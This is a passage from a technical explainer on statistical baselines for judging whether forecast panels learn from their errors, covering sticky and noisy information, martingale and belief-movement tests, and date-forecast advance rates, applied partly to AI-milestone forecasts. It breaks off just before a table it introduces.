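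They also found that the lag varies over time. It shrank during the turbulent 1970s, reached its minimum around 1983–84 and grew again as the economy calmed down. It shrank in recessions too, and forecasters adjusted with little delay after the attacks of September 11, 2001. One plausible reason is that people pay more attention during dramatic events. This complicates tests for learning, because a panel's gain can rise after a big miss even if nobody has examined the panel's record.

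A planner who reads such a survey could in principle exploit the slope by moving the average further in the direction of its latest revision. The benefit may be modest. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation by Crowe that this adjustment would have reduced the mean squared error of consensus forecasts by about 5 percent between 2007 and 2009.

### The same lag in the learning test

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression runs in the opposite time direction from the learning test, which relates a revision to the error before it. The two are easy to connect when the series is a random walk, meaning that its changes are unpredictable and the best forecast for every future date is the latest value. The informed forecast is then simply the latest outcome. Putting that into the equation for the new average gives

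new average − old average = (1 − *L*) × (latest outcome − old average)

The last bracket is now the previous forecast error, so the slope in the learning test is exactly 1 − *L*. Exponential smoothing gives the same formula, although nobody in this group uses it.

| Share not updating (*L*) | Average periods between updates | Slope of later error on revision | Slope of revision on previous error |
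|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |

As more members fail to update, the slope in Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression rises and the slope in the learning test falls. A panel as sticky as their inflation forecasters would have a "learning rate" of 0.45 on a random walk, even if no member had ever looked up an old forecast. The rate is lower for a series that tends to return to a normal level. If 80 percent of any deviation carries over to the next period, the slope for next-period forecasts is 0.8 × 0.45, or 0.36.

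### Do forecasters really leave their answers alone?

Since the two models imply the same slope, economists need other evidence to tell them apart. In *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008) followed inflation forecasts after identifiable shocks, such as jumps in oil prices and changes in monetary policy. The average forecast error took between six months and a year to halve. Errors shrank at a similar speed after different kinds of shock, which fits sticky information, because a forecaster who updates learns about every shock at once. But sticky information also implies that disagreement should grow after a shock, because some forecasters know about it and others don't. Disagreement generally didn't grow, which fits noisy information better. The one exception was among consumers after oil-price shocks.

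Their 2010 paper added evidence for noisy information. The lag differed in size across economic variables, although a single rate of updating should produce the same lag for all of them. The persistence of each variable and the noise in the signals about it accounted for about 20 to 30 percent of the differences.

A more direct approach is to count how many forecasters change their answers. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, did this with 188,639 forecasts of annual economic growth in 36 countries. The forecasts come from a monthly survey by the firm Consensus Economics, in which each panelist can forecast the same year's growth up to 24 times. For the averages, they regressed each three-month revision on the three-month revision before it. Under sticky information,

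new revision = *L* × previous revision + response to news

so the slope is *L* itself. The method has the advantage of not needing any outcomes, and a researcher can therefore apply it to forecasts of events that have not happened yet.

The slope for the average forecasts was about 0.5. If members who had not updated were the cause, around half of all members should have left their forecasts unchanged over any three months, but 80 to 90 percent had changed theirs at least once. This figure is easier to reconcile with the noisy-information model. In that model everyone revises all the time, but forecasters usually round to one decimal place, which hides the smallest changes. Dovern and colleagues cite simulations by Andrade and Le Bihan in which rounding alone reduces the share of visible revisions to about 80 to 90 percent.

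These counts are strong evidence against infrequent but full updating, at least among professionals. They are weaker evidence that forecasters constantly rethink their views, because many of the changes were tiny, and a forecast of a whole year's growth can change just because the statistics office has published one of the quarters. Coibion and Gorodnichenko suggest a looser reading of stickiness, as the rate at which forecasters revise their interpretation of the data. Counting changed forecasts cannot refute that version, but updating in it is no longer all or nothing.

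### The reversal among individuals

In both models, a forecaster's revision should not predict her own next error. Under sticky information, she either does not revise or moves all the way to the best forecast. Under noisy information, a large upward revision sometimes reflects good news and sometimes a signal that was too high. If her gain is right, the two balance out over many rounds. So an individual-level slope of zero would show that the lag comes only from averaging.

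The slope for individual forecasters is often negative. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression on 22 series of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a survey of large financial institutions. The slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series when they used the average forecasts, but negative in 14 when they used individual forecasts. The table gives some of the results from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

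| Forecast variable | Slope for the average | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Real consumption | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |

Over-reaction, which a negative slope indicates, was the more common pattern among individuals, but they moved too little on unemployment and short-term interest rates.

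Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found the reversal in forecasts of US inflation from 1970 to 2020. The slope was 1.12 for the average and −0.20 for the individuals in it. The individual effect is reliable but small, with revisions explaining only about 2 percent of the variation in individual errors. It also does not appear in all forecasts, since the individual slope was +0.41 for economic growth in the euro area, where the data start only in 2000.

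The two studies differ on inflation, even though both used the same survey and price index. Bordalo and colleagues report an individual slope of +0.18 in their main results, not clearly different from zero. One likely reason for the difference is that Broer and Kohlhas first removed each forecaster's average error. An online appendix by Bordalo and colleagues explains that if some forecasters are always more optimistic than others, their errors and revisions can both differ from their colleagues' year after year. This creates a positive slope in the pooled data even if nobody under-reacts. When Bordalo and colleagues allowed for such lasting differences, the number of series with negative slopes rose from 14 to 16.

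A group's average can move too little even when each member moves too far, because each member over-reacts to her own signal but does not react at all to the others' signals. Suppose the three members from the earlier example move three-quarters of the way toward their signals instead of half. Their average rises from 50 to 57.5 and is still 2.5 too low, so the slope for the average is 2.5 / 7.5, or about +0.33. With the signal noise assumed in the example, the slope for individuals is −0.33. The two slopes have opposite signs as long as the members' gain is too high but still below 1.

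The learning test, by contrast, shows no reversal. On a random walk, a member's slope equals her gain, so a member with a gain of 0.75 would seem to learn faster than one with a gain of 0.5. But the member with the higher gain overreacts to noise, and in this example her mean squared error is 25 percent higher.

### Overconfidence, noisy answers and the cost of revising

The most popular explanation for the reversal is that forecasters trust their own information too much. Bordalo and colleagues propose a version in which forecasters give too much weight to whatever the latest news has made more likely. They estimate that forecasters react, on average, about 50 percent more strongly than they should, as the three members did.

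Broer and Kohlhas object that this theory implies over-reaction to every kind of news. Inflation forecasters over-reacted to the previous round's published average but under-reacted to changes in the exchange rate and in unemployment. Broer and Kohlhas instead propose that forecasters overestimate how precise their private information is and also think it is better than other people's. Public data mostly reflect what other people know and do, so a forecaster who misjudges those people can over-react to one piece of public data and under-react to another.

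Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, come closest to testing whether forecasters learn from their own past errors. They found that the form for the Survey of Professional Forecasters shows the latest published figure for each variable in front of the boxes for the new forecasts. They defined public news as this figure minus the forecaster's earlier forecast of it, which is her last forecast error. They related her revisions to her errors on 14 economic variables at once.

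Forecasters did revise in response to these errors, but for most variables and horizons they revised too little. They also stayed too close to their old forecasts for every variable at every horizon. They overdid the rest of the revision, which neither the old forecast nor the published figures could explain. Adam and colleagues interpret this part as private information, and estimate that forecasters underestimate the noise in it by a factor of two to five. A forecaster who trusts her private signals too much will also trust her old forecast too much, because she built it from such signals, and so she will give the published figures too little weight. In this account, her response to her last error is just tracking, since the published figure is new information and appears on the form in front of her.

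Random scatter in the answers could produce much of the same pattern. In Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression, the new forecast is added in the revision and subtracted in the error, so scatter pushes the slope down, whereas in the learning test a shared old forecast pushes it up. Suppose a forecaster's real view is always the best possible one, and news shifts it by a standard deviation of 10 points between rounds. If her reported answers scatter around that view with a standard deviation of 5, the slope is −25 / (100 + 2 × 25), or −0.17. That is close to Broer and Kohlhas's estimate, even though she is not overconfident. Averaging the answers of forty such forecasters removes most of the scatter.

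Bordalo and colleagues tested for this by comparing the revision for one quarter with the error for a different quarter, so that the two no longer shared a forecast. The slopes remained clearly negative, so typing errors and careless rounding are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The test does not rule out scatter that affects all of a person's answers on the same day, such as the effect of a gloomy mood. Adam and colleagues showed that forecasts would improve if each member replaced her unexplained revision with the panel's average unexplained revision. This result is similarly ambiguous, because averaging would remove random scatter just as effectively as private misinformation.

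Reluctance to revise works in the other direction. Professional forecasters sell a story about the economy along with their numbers, and clients may dislike a story that keeps changing. Coibion and Gorodnichenko model a forecaster who knows the best forecast but minimises her squared error plus a penalty, *α* times the squared change from her last forecast. She then moves only a fraction 1 / (1 + *α*) of the way towards the best forecast, and the slope of her later errors on her revisions is *α*. With *α* = 1.23 she would move 45 percent of the way, and a panel of such forecasters would reproduce the inflation result even though none of them lacked information. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that reputation is the main cause, because they found similar results for consumers and for expectations inferred from financial markets, where there are no clients to please. The individual data also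 count against this explanation, since the penalty makes every member's slope positive. It could help explain the forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates, but not most of the others.

Not everyone agrees that individuals over-react. In *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, Fuhrer (2019) used individual answers from several surveys and concluded that forecasters smooth their response to new information and stay anchored to their past forecasts. This held for inflation, unemployment, interest rates and growth at all horizons, and he rejected both the sticky and the noisy model at the individual level. Dovern and colleagues also found smoothing in individual growth forecasts. When they regressed each revision on the one before, the slope was 0.20 for individuals and 0.40 for averages in the same version of the regression. Scatter cannot explain the positive slope for individuals,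 because two successive revisions share the middle forecast with opposite signs, so scatter would push the slope below zero.

The disagreement comes partly from using different tests. Fuhrer examined whether a forecaster's earlier answers predict her revisions, while Bordalo and colleagues examined whether her revisions predict her errors. The same person can fail both tests by revising too little when public figures come out and too much in response to a private hunch, which is roughly how Adam and colleagues describe professional forecasters. Random variation in forecasts may also contribute to Fuhrer's result. According to Bordalo and colleagues, he found that forecasters who were above the consensus tend to revise downward afterward. A forecaster who was above the consensus by chance would also revise downward if she gave her usual answer the next time.

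### Medians and changing membership

Expert panels often publish only a median, which can lag for reasons unrelated to how members think. The simplest is that some members did not revisit their answers. *L* could be much higher on a panel where old answers stand until someone changes them than in the economic surveys, where professional economists fill in a form every month or quarter.

When some forecasters fail to update, a median also moves more erratically than an average. Suppose five experts predict that a milestone will arrive in 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036 and 2038, so the median is 2034. News then arrives that should bring every date forward by five years, but only two experts update. If the two with the latest dates update, they move to 2031 and 2033 and the median falls to 2032. If the two with the earliest dates update, they move to 2025 and 2027 and the median stays at 2034. The average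 falls by two years in both cases. The formulas for *L* therefore apply to averages, and putting medians into them may give a misleading answer.

Changes in membership can be more misleading, because they can reverse the direction of the apparent revision. Suppose a panel's members predict 2030, 2033, 2036, 2039 and 2042, so the median is 2036. The two members with the earliest dates leave. The other three each bring their dates forward by four years, to 2032, 2035 and 2038. Two new members join, with predictions of 2040 and 2045. The new median is 2038, two years later than before, although everyone who answered twice moved four years earlier. If someone's predicted date had recently passed without the milestone being reached, an observer might well conclude that the panel had learned to be more cautious.

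Turnover is considerable even in well-run surveys. The typical panelist in Bordalo and colleagues' data contributed for about 16 quarters, in series that mostly cover several decades. To check whether turnover affected their results, they kept only forecasters who had answered in both of the rounds they compared, and the results held up. Dovern and colleagues had to match forecasters by hand where banks had merged or changed their names, since a renamed bank would otherwise have looked like one member leaving and another joining. Both precautions depend on knowing who gave each answer. If a survey draws a new sample of experts each time, researchers can't observe anyone's revision and have to assume that the new respondents would have given the same answers as the old ones.

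## How does the baseline change when the forecast is a probability or a date?

In the earlier examples, forecasters predicted a number, such as a benchmark score, and soon saw the true figure. Many forecasts about AI instead give the probability that something will happen before a deadline, or the date it will happen. Rational forecasts of both kinds can drift in one direction for years, and their errors can stay unknown for just as long.

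### Why a good probability can fall every day

Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and a forecaster gives the probability that a 0 will come up at least once. The correct probability starts at 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. It falls to 61 percent after one roll without a 0, and further misses lower it to 57, 52, 47, 41, 34, 27, 19, 10 and finally 0. A reader gave this example in the comments on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast thousands of events.

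The forecast will probably fall on the first day, but lowering it in advance would not improve it. It has a 90 percent chance of falling by 3.9 points and a 10 percent chance of rising by 34.9 points, so the expected change is zero. This is called the martingale property, which means that the average of the possible future forecasts equals the present forecast. Rational probabilities must have it, since a forecaster who expected to say 60 percent tomorrow, on average, would have no reason to say 65 percent today. The property restricts only the average, so a forecast can still have a large chance of a small fall and a small chance of a large rise.

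Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that such lopsided odds are common even when no deadline is approaching. His example is a January 2022 forecast that gave Emmanuel Macron a 60 percent chance of re-election as French president. A forecaster who considers Macron the favourite should also expect the next piece of news to favour him more often than not. Good news might raise her forecast to 63 percent, and bad news, which would surprise her more, might lower it to 54 percent. Her expected forecast then stays at 60 percent if good news is twice as likely as bad. If the campaign goes as she expected, her forecast will climb steadily, and her earlier forecasts will look too cautious.

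The martingale property also gives a baseline for the learning test. For a yes-or-no event, the error is 1 minus the forecast if the event happens and 0 minus the forecast if it doesn't. Suppose a researcher watches many games with the die and regresses the first day's revision on the final error of the first forecast. Later revisions average zero whatever happened on the first day, so the slope equals the average squared revision divided by the average squared error, which here is 0.0135 / 0.227, or about 0.06. The slope is positive for every rational forecaster who revises at all, even though she cannot have been responding to an error that nobody knew yet.

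### Does a steady trend show sluggishness?

Some critics treat a steady trend in a forecast as a fault. In a Facebook post that Lewis quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained about watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" years after he had reached the same view. He thought a sane person's beliefs would follow a random walk. He also wondered whether Metaculus would give saner answers if it asked what its own forecast would be in three years.

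Yudkowsky's question about future forecasts is a fair test of the martingale property. If users now say 65 percent but expect to say 75 percent, on average, in three years, they should say 75 percent today. A random walk with equal chances of a step up or down is a much stronger requirement, and the forecast for the die does not meet it. Lewis argues that rational forecasts follow this kind of walk only in special cases, such as a yes-or-no question near 50 percent.

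Being ahead of the crowd is weak evidence too. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90 percent and one person says 99 percent. The event happens on nine of them, and the crowd moves toward her as the evidence comes in. She appears to have seen those nine events coming early, but her average squared error is 0.098 and the crowd's is 0.090, because of her large error on the tenth question.

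The blogger Scott Alexander noticed a wartime Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day. He suggested that many people might have predicted an 80 percent chance of occupation before events cut the true figure to about 10 percent. A few newcomers would then enter 10 percent each day while the old predictions stayed in the average, producing the same lag as in the sticky-information model. He acknowledged that the site's actual formula was somewhat better than a simple average.

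*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested this idea on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, using the community prediction, which is the median forecast. The analyst checked whether a change on one day predicted the change on the next. If forecasts lagged in the way Alexander described, a rise should tend to follow a rise. Across all the questions, a rise tended to precede a fall instead. The analyst attributed this to scatter, since a median that is too high by chance one day usually comes back down the next.

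Questions with more predictions should have less scatter, and the busiest ones showed slight momentum, with a correlation the analyst estimated by eye at about 0.1. Over two days, the correlation vanished. The analyst admitted torturing the data to find even this much and was not fully convinced the effect was real. Scatter and stale answers push the correlation in opposite directions, so a figure near zero does not rule out either. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a large lag on the busy questions.

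A rational probability forecast has the martingale property, meaning that its expected future value equals its current value. Log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, generally lack this property. Suppose a forecast of 80 percent will move either to 95 percent, with a probability of two thirds, or to 50 percent. The average forecast stays at 80 percent, but the average log-odds rise from 1.39 to 1.96. A researcher who worked in log-odds would therefore find a trend in a rational forecast.

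Lewis prefers to test for sluggishness by checking calibration, which means comparing stated probabilities with how often the events happened. Events that a forecaster rates at 80 percent should happen about 80 percent of the time, whether that was her first answer or her tenth. If her first answers are well calibrated but her later ones are increasingly underconfident, she is probably updating too slowly. This test requires a long record over many questions. A single falling line on a chart is weak evidence at best, because although sluggish crowds may well produce such lines more often than rational ones, about 35 percent of the games with the die also produce one.

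### How much should a probability move?

The martingale property also limits the size of revisions. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures a forecaster's uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability, and her movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. Uncertainty is 0.25 when *p* is 50 percent and zero when she is certain. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives. If she ends up knowing the answer, her expected movement equals her initial uncertainty.

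In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and forecasts the probability that both are heads. She starts at 25 percent, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to zero, and her movement is 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, and her movement is 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

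The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast moves from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The average of *q* is *p*, so the right side averages zero. By the same expression, excess movement indicates that forecasts tend to drift back toward 50 percent, as they do when people overreact to news. Too little movement indicates that forecasts tend to continue away from 50 percent, as they do when people underreact.

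Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance, and a report then raises the justified forecast to 80 percent or lowers it to 20 percent, with equal likelihood. The table follows four forecasters until the outcome is known, assuming the report is favourable. An unfavourable report gives the same totals because the example is symmetrical.

| Reaction to the report | Forecast after a favourable report | Squared change at the report | Expected squared change at the outcome | Total |
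|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Moves halfway | 65% | 0.0225 | 0.1825 | 0.205 |
| Moves fully | 80% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Moves too far | 95% | 0.2025 | 0.1825 | 0.385 |

The expected total for a rational forecaster is 0.25. The forecaster who moves halfway falls short of it and the one who moves too far exceeds it, but the one who ignores the report passes the test. Augenblick and Rabin consider this reasonable in many situations, since a rational person can miss news. Forecasters who update rarely but fully, as in the sticky-information model, therefore also pass, but their average forecast does not. If half of a panel moves to 80 percent and the other half stays at 50, the average is 65 percent, as in the second row of the table.

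The test is not valid for a single question on which the forecast moved little. In a game where the die never shows a 0, a rational forecaster's total movement is only 0.046, about a fifth of the expected 0.227. The average is higher because of games in which a 0 comes up late, after the forecast has fallen a long way. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single path can move too much to be rational but never too little. For a rational forecast that starts at 50 percent, the probability that total movement exceeds 2.69 is at most 5 percent.

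They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made 593,218 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The excess seems to be a personal trait. Among people who forecast more often than average, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only 4.6 percent too much, or 1.2 percent excluding the smallest trades.

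Augenblick and Rabin also tested an algorithm that estimates a baseball team's chance of winning as the game goes on, by looking up how often teams in similar situations won in the past. Its forecasts moved 7 percent too little, which in a person would suggest caution. For the algorithm, they suggest that baseball may have changed since those past games, or that the algorithm groups situations too coarsely.

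Random scatter in the answers always adds movement. If the scatter has a variance of *s*², it adds 2*s*² per revision on average. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) makes the same allowance when testing a language model's beliefs. Scatter with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points adds only 0.005 per revision, but over fifty revisions it adds 0.25, the whole expected movement of a question that starts at 50 percent. To explain the volunteers' excess, the scatter would need a standard deviation of about 13 points near 50 percent, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible as measurement error. Scatter can also hide updates that are too small. In the table, a standard deviation of 15 points in the middle answer would exactly make up the shortfall of the forecaster who moves halfway.

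Opposite mistakes can also cancel out in a single total. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster could therefore move too much in quiet months and too little after a major result, and still have about the right total.

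The identity also explains why *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that predictions were less accurate on questions where they had moved more. One reader remarked that, at face value, this meant updating made the predictions worse. But for a rational forecaster, *p*(1 − *p*) is both the expected movement and the expected squared error of the first forecast, which is 0.25 for a question that starts at 50 percent and 0.09 for one that starts at 90 percent. Hard questions therefore produce more movement and larger errors even when every revision is an improvement.

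### Dates whose errors nobody knows yet

Nobody can calculate the error in a date forecast until the milestone arrives. Researchers relating revisions to errors can therefore use only milestones that have arrived, and these are disproportionately the early ones.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 milestones a hazard of 5 percent a year, meaning that a milestone that has not yet arrived has a 5 percent chance of arriving in the next year. Her median forecast for each is year 14, the first year by which the chance of arrival exceeds one half. After six years, about 26 milestones have arrived, all of them between 8 and 13 years before her median date. The errors for the other 74 can't be calculated yet. A researcher who scored only the 26 would conclude that she is far too pessimistic about progress, and might advise her to make all her dates earlier, which would make her forecasts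 worse.

If a forecaster predicted 2024 and the milestone has not arrived by 2026, the error is at least +2 years, but its final size is unknown. Dropping such cases leaves out the late arrivals, while entering them as +2 understates the errors.

Scoring can also be incomplete because overdue questions go unresolved. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* mentions that someone who wrote many of the site's AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks. He had not done so eighteen months later.

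Researchers also cannot simply switch to the movement test when the forecast is a single date. Augenblick and Rabin extend their identity to expected values, such as the average of all the dates a forecaster considers possible. For a rational forecaster, the expected squared movement of that average must equal the expected fall in the variance of those dates. But a single published date does not reveal the variance. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without some information about the forecaster's uncertainty, any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster, however large its jumps.

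### The forecast that is always thirty years away

Without errors to work with, researchers can calculate the advance rate, which is the number of years the predicted date moved later divided by the number of years between the two forecasts. If a panel says 2050 in 2016 and 2053 in 2022, its advance rate is 3/6, or 0.5. A rate of 0 means the date stayed fixed, a rate of 1 means the milestone stayed equally far away, and a negative rate means the date moved earlier.

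Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes Platt's Law, an AI version of the old joke that fusion power is always thirty years away. Charles Platt observed that forecasts of transformative AI tend to fall about thirty years after they are made. Alexander suggests that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable. Thirty years is soon enough to interest the audience, but late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can hold her to it.

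A simple null model for date forecasts is the constant-distance forecaster, who always says the milestone is the same number of years away. Her forecasts can look accurate for a while. Suppose she always says six years, and the milestone arrives in 2023. Her 2016 forecast of 2022 was off by only one year, but her 2022 forecast of 2028 was off by five. The larger error doesn't mean she got worse at forecasting, because she never used any evidence.

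Alexander contrasts her with an ideal world in which experts name the same date every time unless they get new information. In the AI surveys he compared, the median milestone fell about halfway between the two. But every year without an arrival is itself new information, because it rules out the earliest dates.

A milestone with a constant 5 percent annual hazard has a 0.95ⁿ chance of not having arrived after *n* years, which falls to one half at *n* = 13.5. If a year passes without an arrival, the hazard is still 5 percent, so the median is again 13.5 years away. The forecaster's median date therefore moves one year later each year, an advance rate of exactly 1. With a hazard of about 2.3 percent, the median stays thirty years away, and a rational forecaster who believed in that hazard would give the same answers as someone repeating the joke that fusion is always thirty years away.

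Her forecasts do not break the martingale property. At a hazard of 5 percent, the mean wait is 20 years. Over the next year, there is a 95 percent chance that the milestone does not arrive, which moves the mean date one year later, and a 5 percent chance that it does, which moves the mean date 19 years earlier. The expected changes cancel, as they did for the die. But the property holds for the mean and not for the median, which surveys usually publish. On average, the median date moves about 0.3 years later each year, even counting the years when the milestone arrives.

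Unlike the constant-distance forecaster, the constant-hazard forecaster commits to how many milestones should arrive by a given time, and she can be wrong about that. Among 100 such milestones, she expects about 5 to arrive in the first year and about 26 within the first six years. A constant hazard is also a strong assumption. It might suit a problem that depends on one unpredictable insight, but not a project that passes through visible stages, where the chance of completion should rise as the work advances.

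### When the date recedes faster than the calendar

A rational forecaster who does not know the hazard should produce an advance rate above 1 if nothing has happened, even though this means the milestone gets further away as time passes. Each year without the milestone makes a low hazard more plausible, so she moves her date later both because a year has gone and because she now expects slower progress.

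Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give a convenient formula for this case. They represent beliefs about the unknown hazard by a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers with two settings, a shape *S* and a rate *T*. Roughly, the forecaster believes as if she had already seen *S* events in *T* years. To find the chance that nothing arrives in the next *t* years, they average over all possible hazards, which gives

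chance of no arrival = (1 + *t*/*T*)⁻ˢ

After *t* quiet years the distribution keeps its shape, and its rate rises from *T* to *T* + *t*.

With a shape of 2 and a rate of 20 years, the median wait is the value of *t* at which (1 + *t*/20)² = 2, or 20 × (√2 − 1) = 8.3 years. After six years with no arrival, the rate is 26 years and the median wait is 26 × (√2 − 1) = 10.8 years. Counting from the start, the median date has moved from year 8.3 to year 16.8, or 8.5 years in six, an advance rate of 1.41 years per year. In general, the advance rate is 2 raised to the power 1/*S*, where *S* is the shape, so it approaches 1 as the forecaster becomes surer of the hazard.

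The advance rate depends on the shape of her first forecast. The table compares several shapes, assuming six years pass without an arrival or other news.

| Belief at the start | Median date at the start | Median date six years later | Advance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around year 20, standard deviation 5 years | year 20.0 | year 20.0 | 0.00 |
| Equally likely at any time in the next 20 years | year 10.0 | year 13.0 | 0.50 |
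| Constant hazard of 5% a year | year 13.5 | year 19.5 | 1.00 |
| Unknown hazard, shape 2, rate 20 years | year 8.3 | year 16.8 | 1.41 |
| Unknown hazard, shape 1, rate 20 years | year 20.0 | year 32.0 | 2.00 |

The last row matches the rule that Sevilla and Erdil recommend for something that has not happened in 20 years of observation. Under this rule, the median further wait equals the time already spent waiting. They warn that the rule works poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait, because it treats very low hazards as unlikely from the start.

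All of these forecasters are tracking. The one in the fourth row bases her forecasts only on her original beliefs and the number of quiet years, but an observer could easily think she had learned from a mistake. Her first median date is year 8.3. If someone asks her again in year 9, after that date has passed, she answers year 21. She has moved her forecast by almost 13 years after missing by less than one year so far.

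Researchers can calculate this baseline for a real forecaster if they know her probabilities for several dates, which is a good reason for surveys to ask for the 10 and 90 percent dates as well as the median. Suppose she originally gave a 20 percent chance that the milestone would have arrived by now, and it has not. Half of the remaining 80 percent falls before the date by which she originally gave a 60 percent chance of arrival. That date should be her new median if she has seen no other news.

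Forecasters usually do get other news, and the advance rate combines its effect with that of the quiet years. An advance rate of 0.5 could come from a forecaster who thought every year equally likely, as in the second row of the table, or from one who believed in a constant hazard and then saw encouraging results that offset half of the drift.

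## How is a null model fitted, simulated and compared with real forecasts?

To build a null model and compare it with real forecasts, a researcher follows six steps.

1. Choose the statistic, such as the slope of revisions on previous errors, before seeing its value in the real data.
2. Write the no-learning rule, such as adding a fixed fraction of the latest error to the old forecast, plus some random scatter. Any rule that only tracks will do.
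3. Set the gain, the scatter and any assumed growth rate, using evidence other than the statistic from step 1.
4. Simulate the forecasts. For each real survey date, apply the rule to the outcomes that were available by then.
5. Compute the same statistic from the simulated forecasts. If the real figures are medians rounded to whole years, take medians and round them here too.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several thousand times and see where the real value falls among the simulated ones. If only 2 percent of the simulated slopes are as steep as the real one, the rule explains it poorly.

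Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, followed much of this procedure for forecasts of US interest rates and economic growth. They gave simulated forecasters initial beliefs, fed them US data as it became available, and subjected the simulated forecasts to the tests that real forecasters usually fail.

The restriction to data available at the time is important because a simulated forecaster who knew about a pattern in past errors decades early would set an unfair standard for the real ones. Farmer and colleagues cite a warning by the economist Anna Cieslak that such a pattern may be easy to see afterward but would have been much harder to find in real time.

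Step 4 uses the actual outcomes, so the simulated slopes differ only because of scatter. The researcher can also generate new outcomes for each run, which shows how much the slope could vary by chance if history had gone differently. This requires a second model for the outcomes.

### Setting the gain

If the researcher chooses the gain that best reproduces the observed slope, the null model will almost always pass, because some gain can reproduce nearly any slope. Suppose a panel with a slope of 0.8 has reviewed its record and changed its methods. A researcher who sets the gain so that the simulated slopes centre on 0.8 will still conclude that tracking explains the data.

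She therefore needs outside evidence, and can start by estimating the scatter. If panelists answer the same question twice in a week without any relevant news, the differences between each panelist's two answers are scatter. The variance of these differences is twice the variance of the scatter in one answer, so if the differences have a variance of 50, the scatter has a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 points.

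Next she can estimate the gain from how the same people responded to results on other questions. Suppose their slope there was 0.44 and their errors had a variance of 125. Scatter accounts for 25 of that variance, so the real surprises have a variance of 100. The slope times the variance of the errors is 55, which equals the scatter's variance plus the gain times the variance of the surprises. The gain is therefore (55 − 25) / 100 = 0.3. If she had used 0.44 as the gain and then added scatter, her simulated slopes would have averaged 0.55.

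The other questions should have about the same forecast horizon. *Beating the “pros” with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts* finds that rigidity in the Survey of Professional Forecasters rises from near zero for quarters that have already ended to 0.81 for forecasts more than two quarters ahead. If this rigidity is the weight on the old forecast, the gain falls from nearly 1 to about 0.19. A gain estimated from forecasts of the next month would therefore be far too high for a forecast of the next decade.

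The researcher can also estimate the gain from an earlier period, such as the first ten years of a survey, and test the null model on the next ten. This assumes that the gain stayed the same. However she obtains the gain, she should try a range of values. With the scatter and surprises above, gains from 0.2 to 0.5 give average slopes from 0.36 to 0.60.

Farmer and colleagues did not separate fitting from testing in this way, because they fitted their model to the same anomalies they wanted to explain. Their simulated forecasters made biased forecasts, repeated their errors and revised too little, as real ones do. But the result depended on the forecasters' initial beliefs. In further simulations, where Farmer and colleagues knew the true process, forecasters under-reacted to news if they initially expected interest rates to be less persistent than they were, over-reacted if they expected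 too much persistence, and showed no anomaly if their beliefs were centred on the truth.

They defend the starting beliefs they chose as broad and historically reasonable. Interest rates had been fairly stable before 1951, so a forecaster at that time had little reason to expect the long rise and fall that followed. This makes a good case that careful forecasters could fail the usual tests for decades. It is weaker evidence that real forecasters failed for this reason, since other starting beliefs would have produced the opposite failure.

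### Shuffling the outcomes

The simplest null model needs no gain. The researcher keeps each pair of old and new forecasts together and randomly reassigns the outcomes among the milestones. This breaks any connection between a revision and that milestone's outcome, but leaves the mathematical coupling in place.

Suppose a panel forecast five milestones in 2018 and again in 2021, and all five arrived between 2022 and 2026. The last two columns show one possible shuffle.

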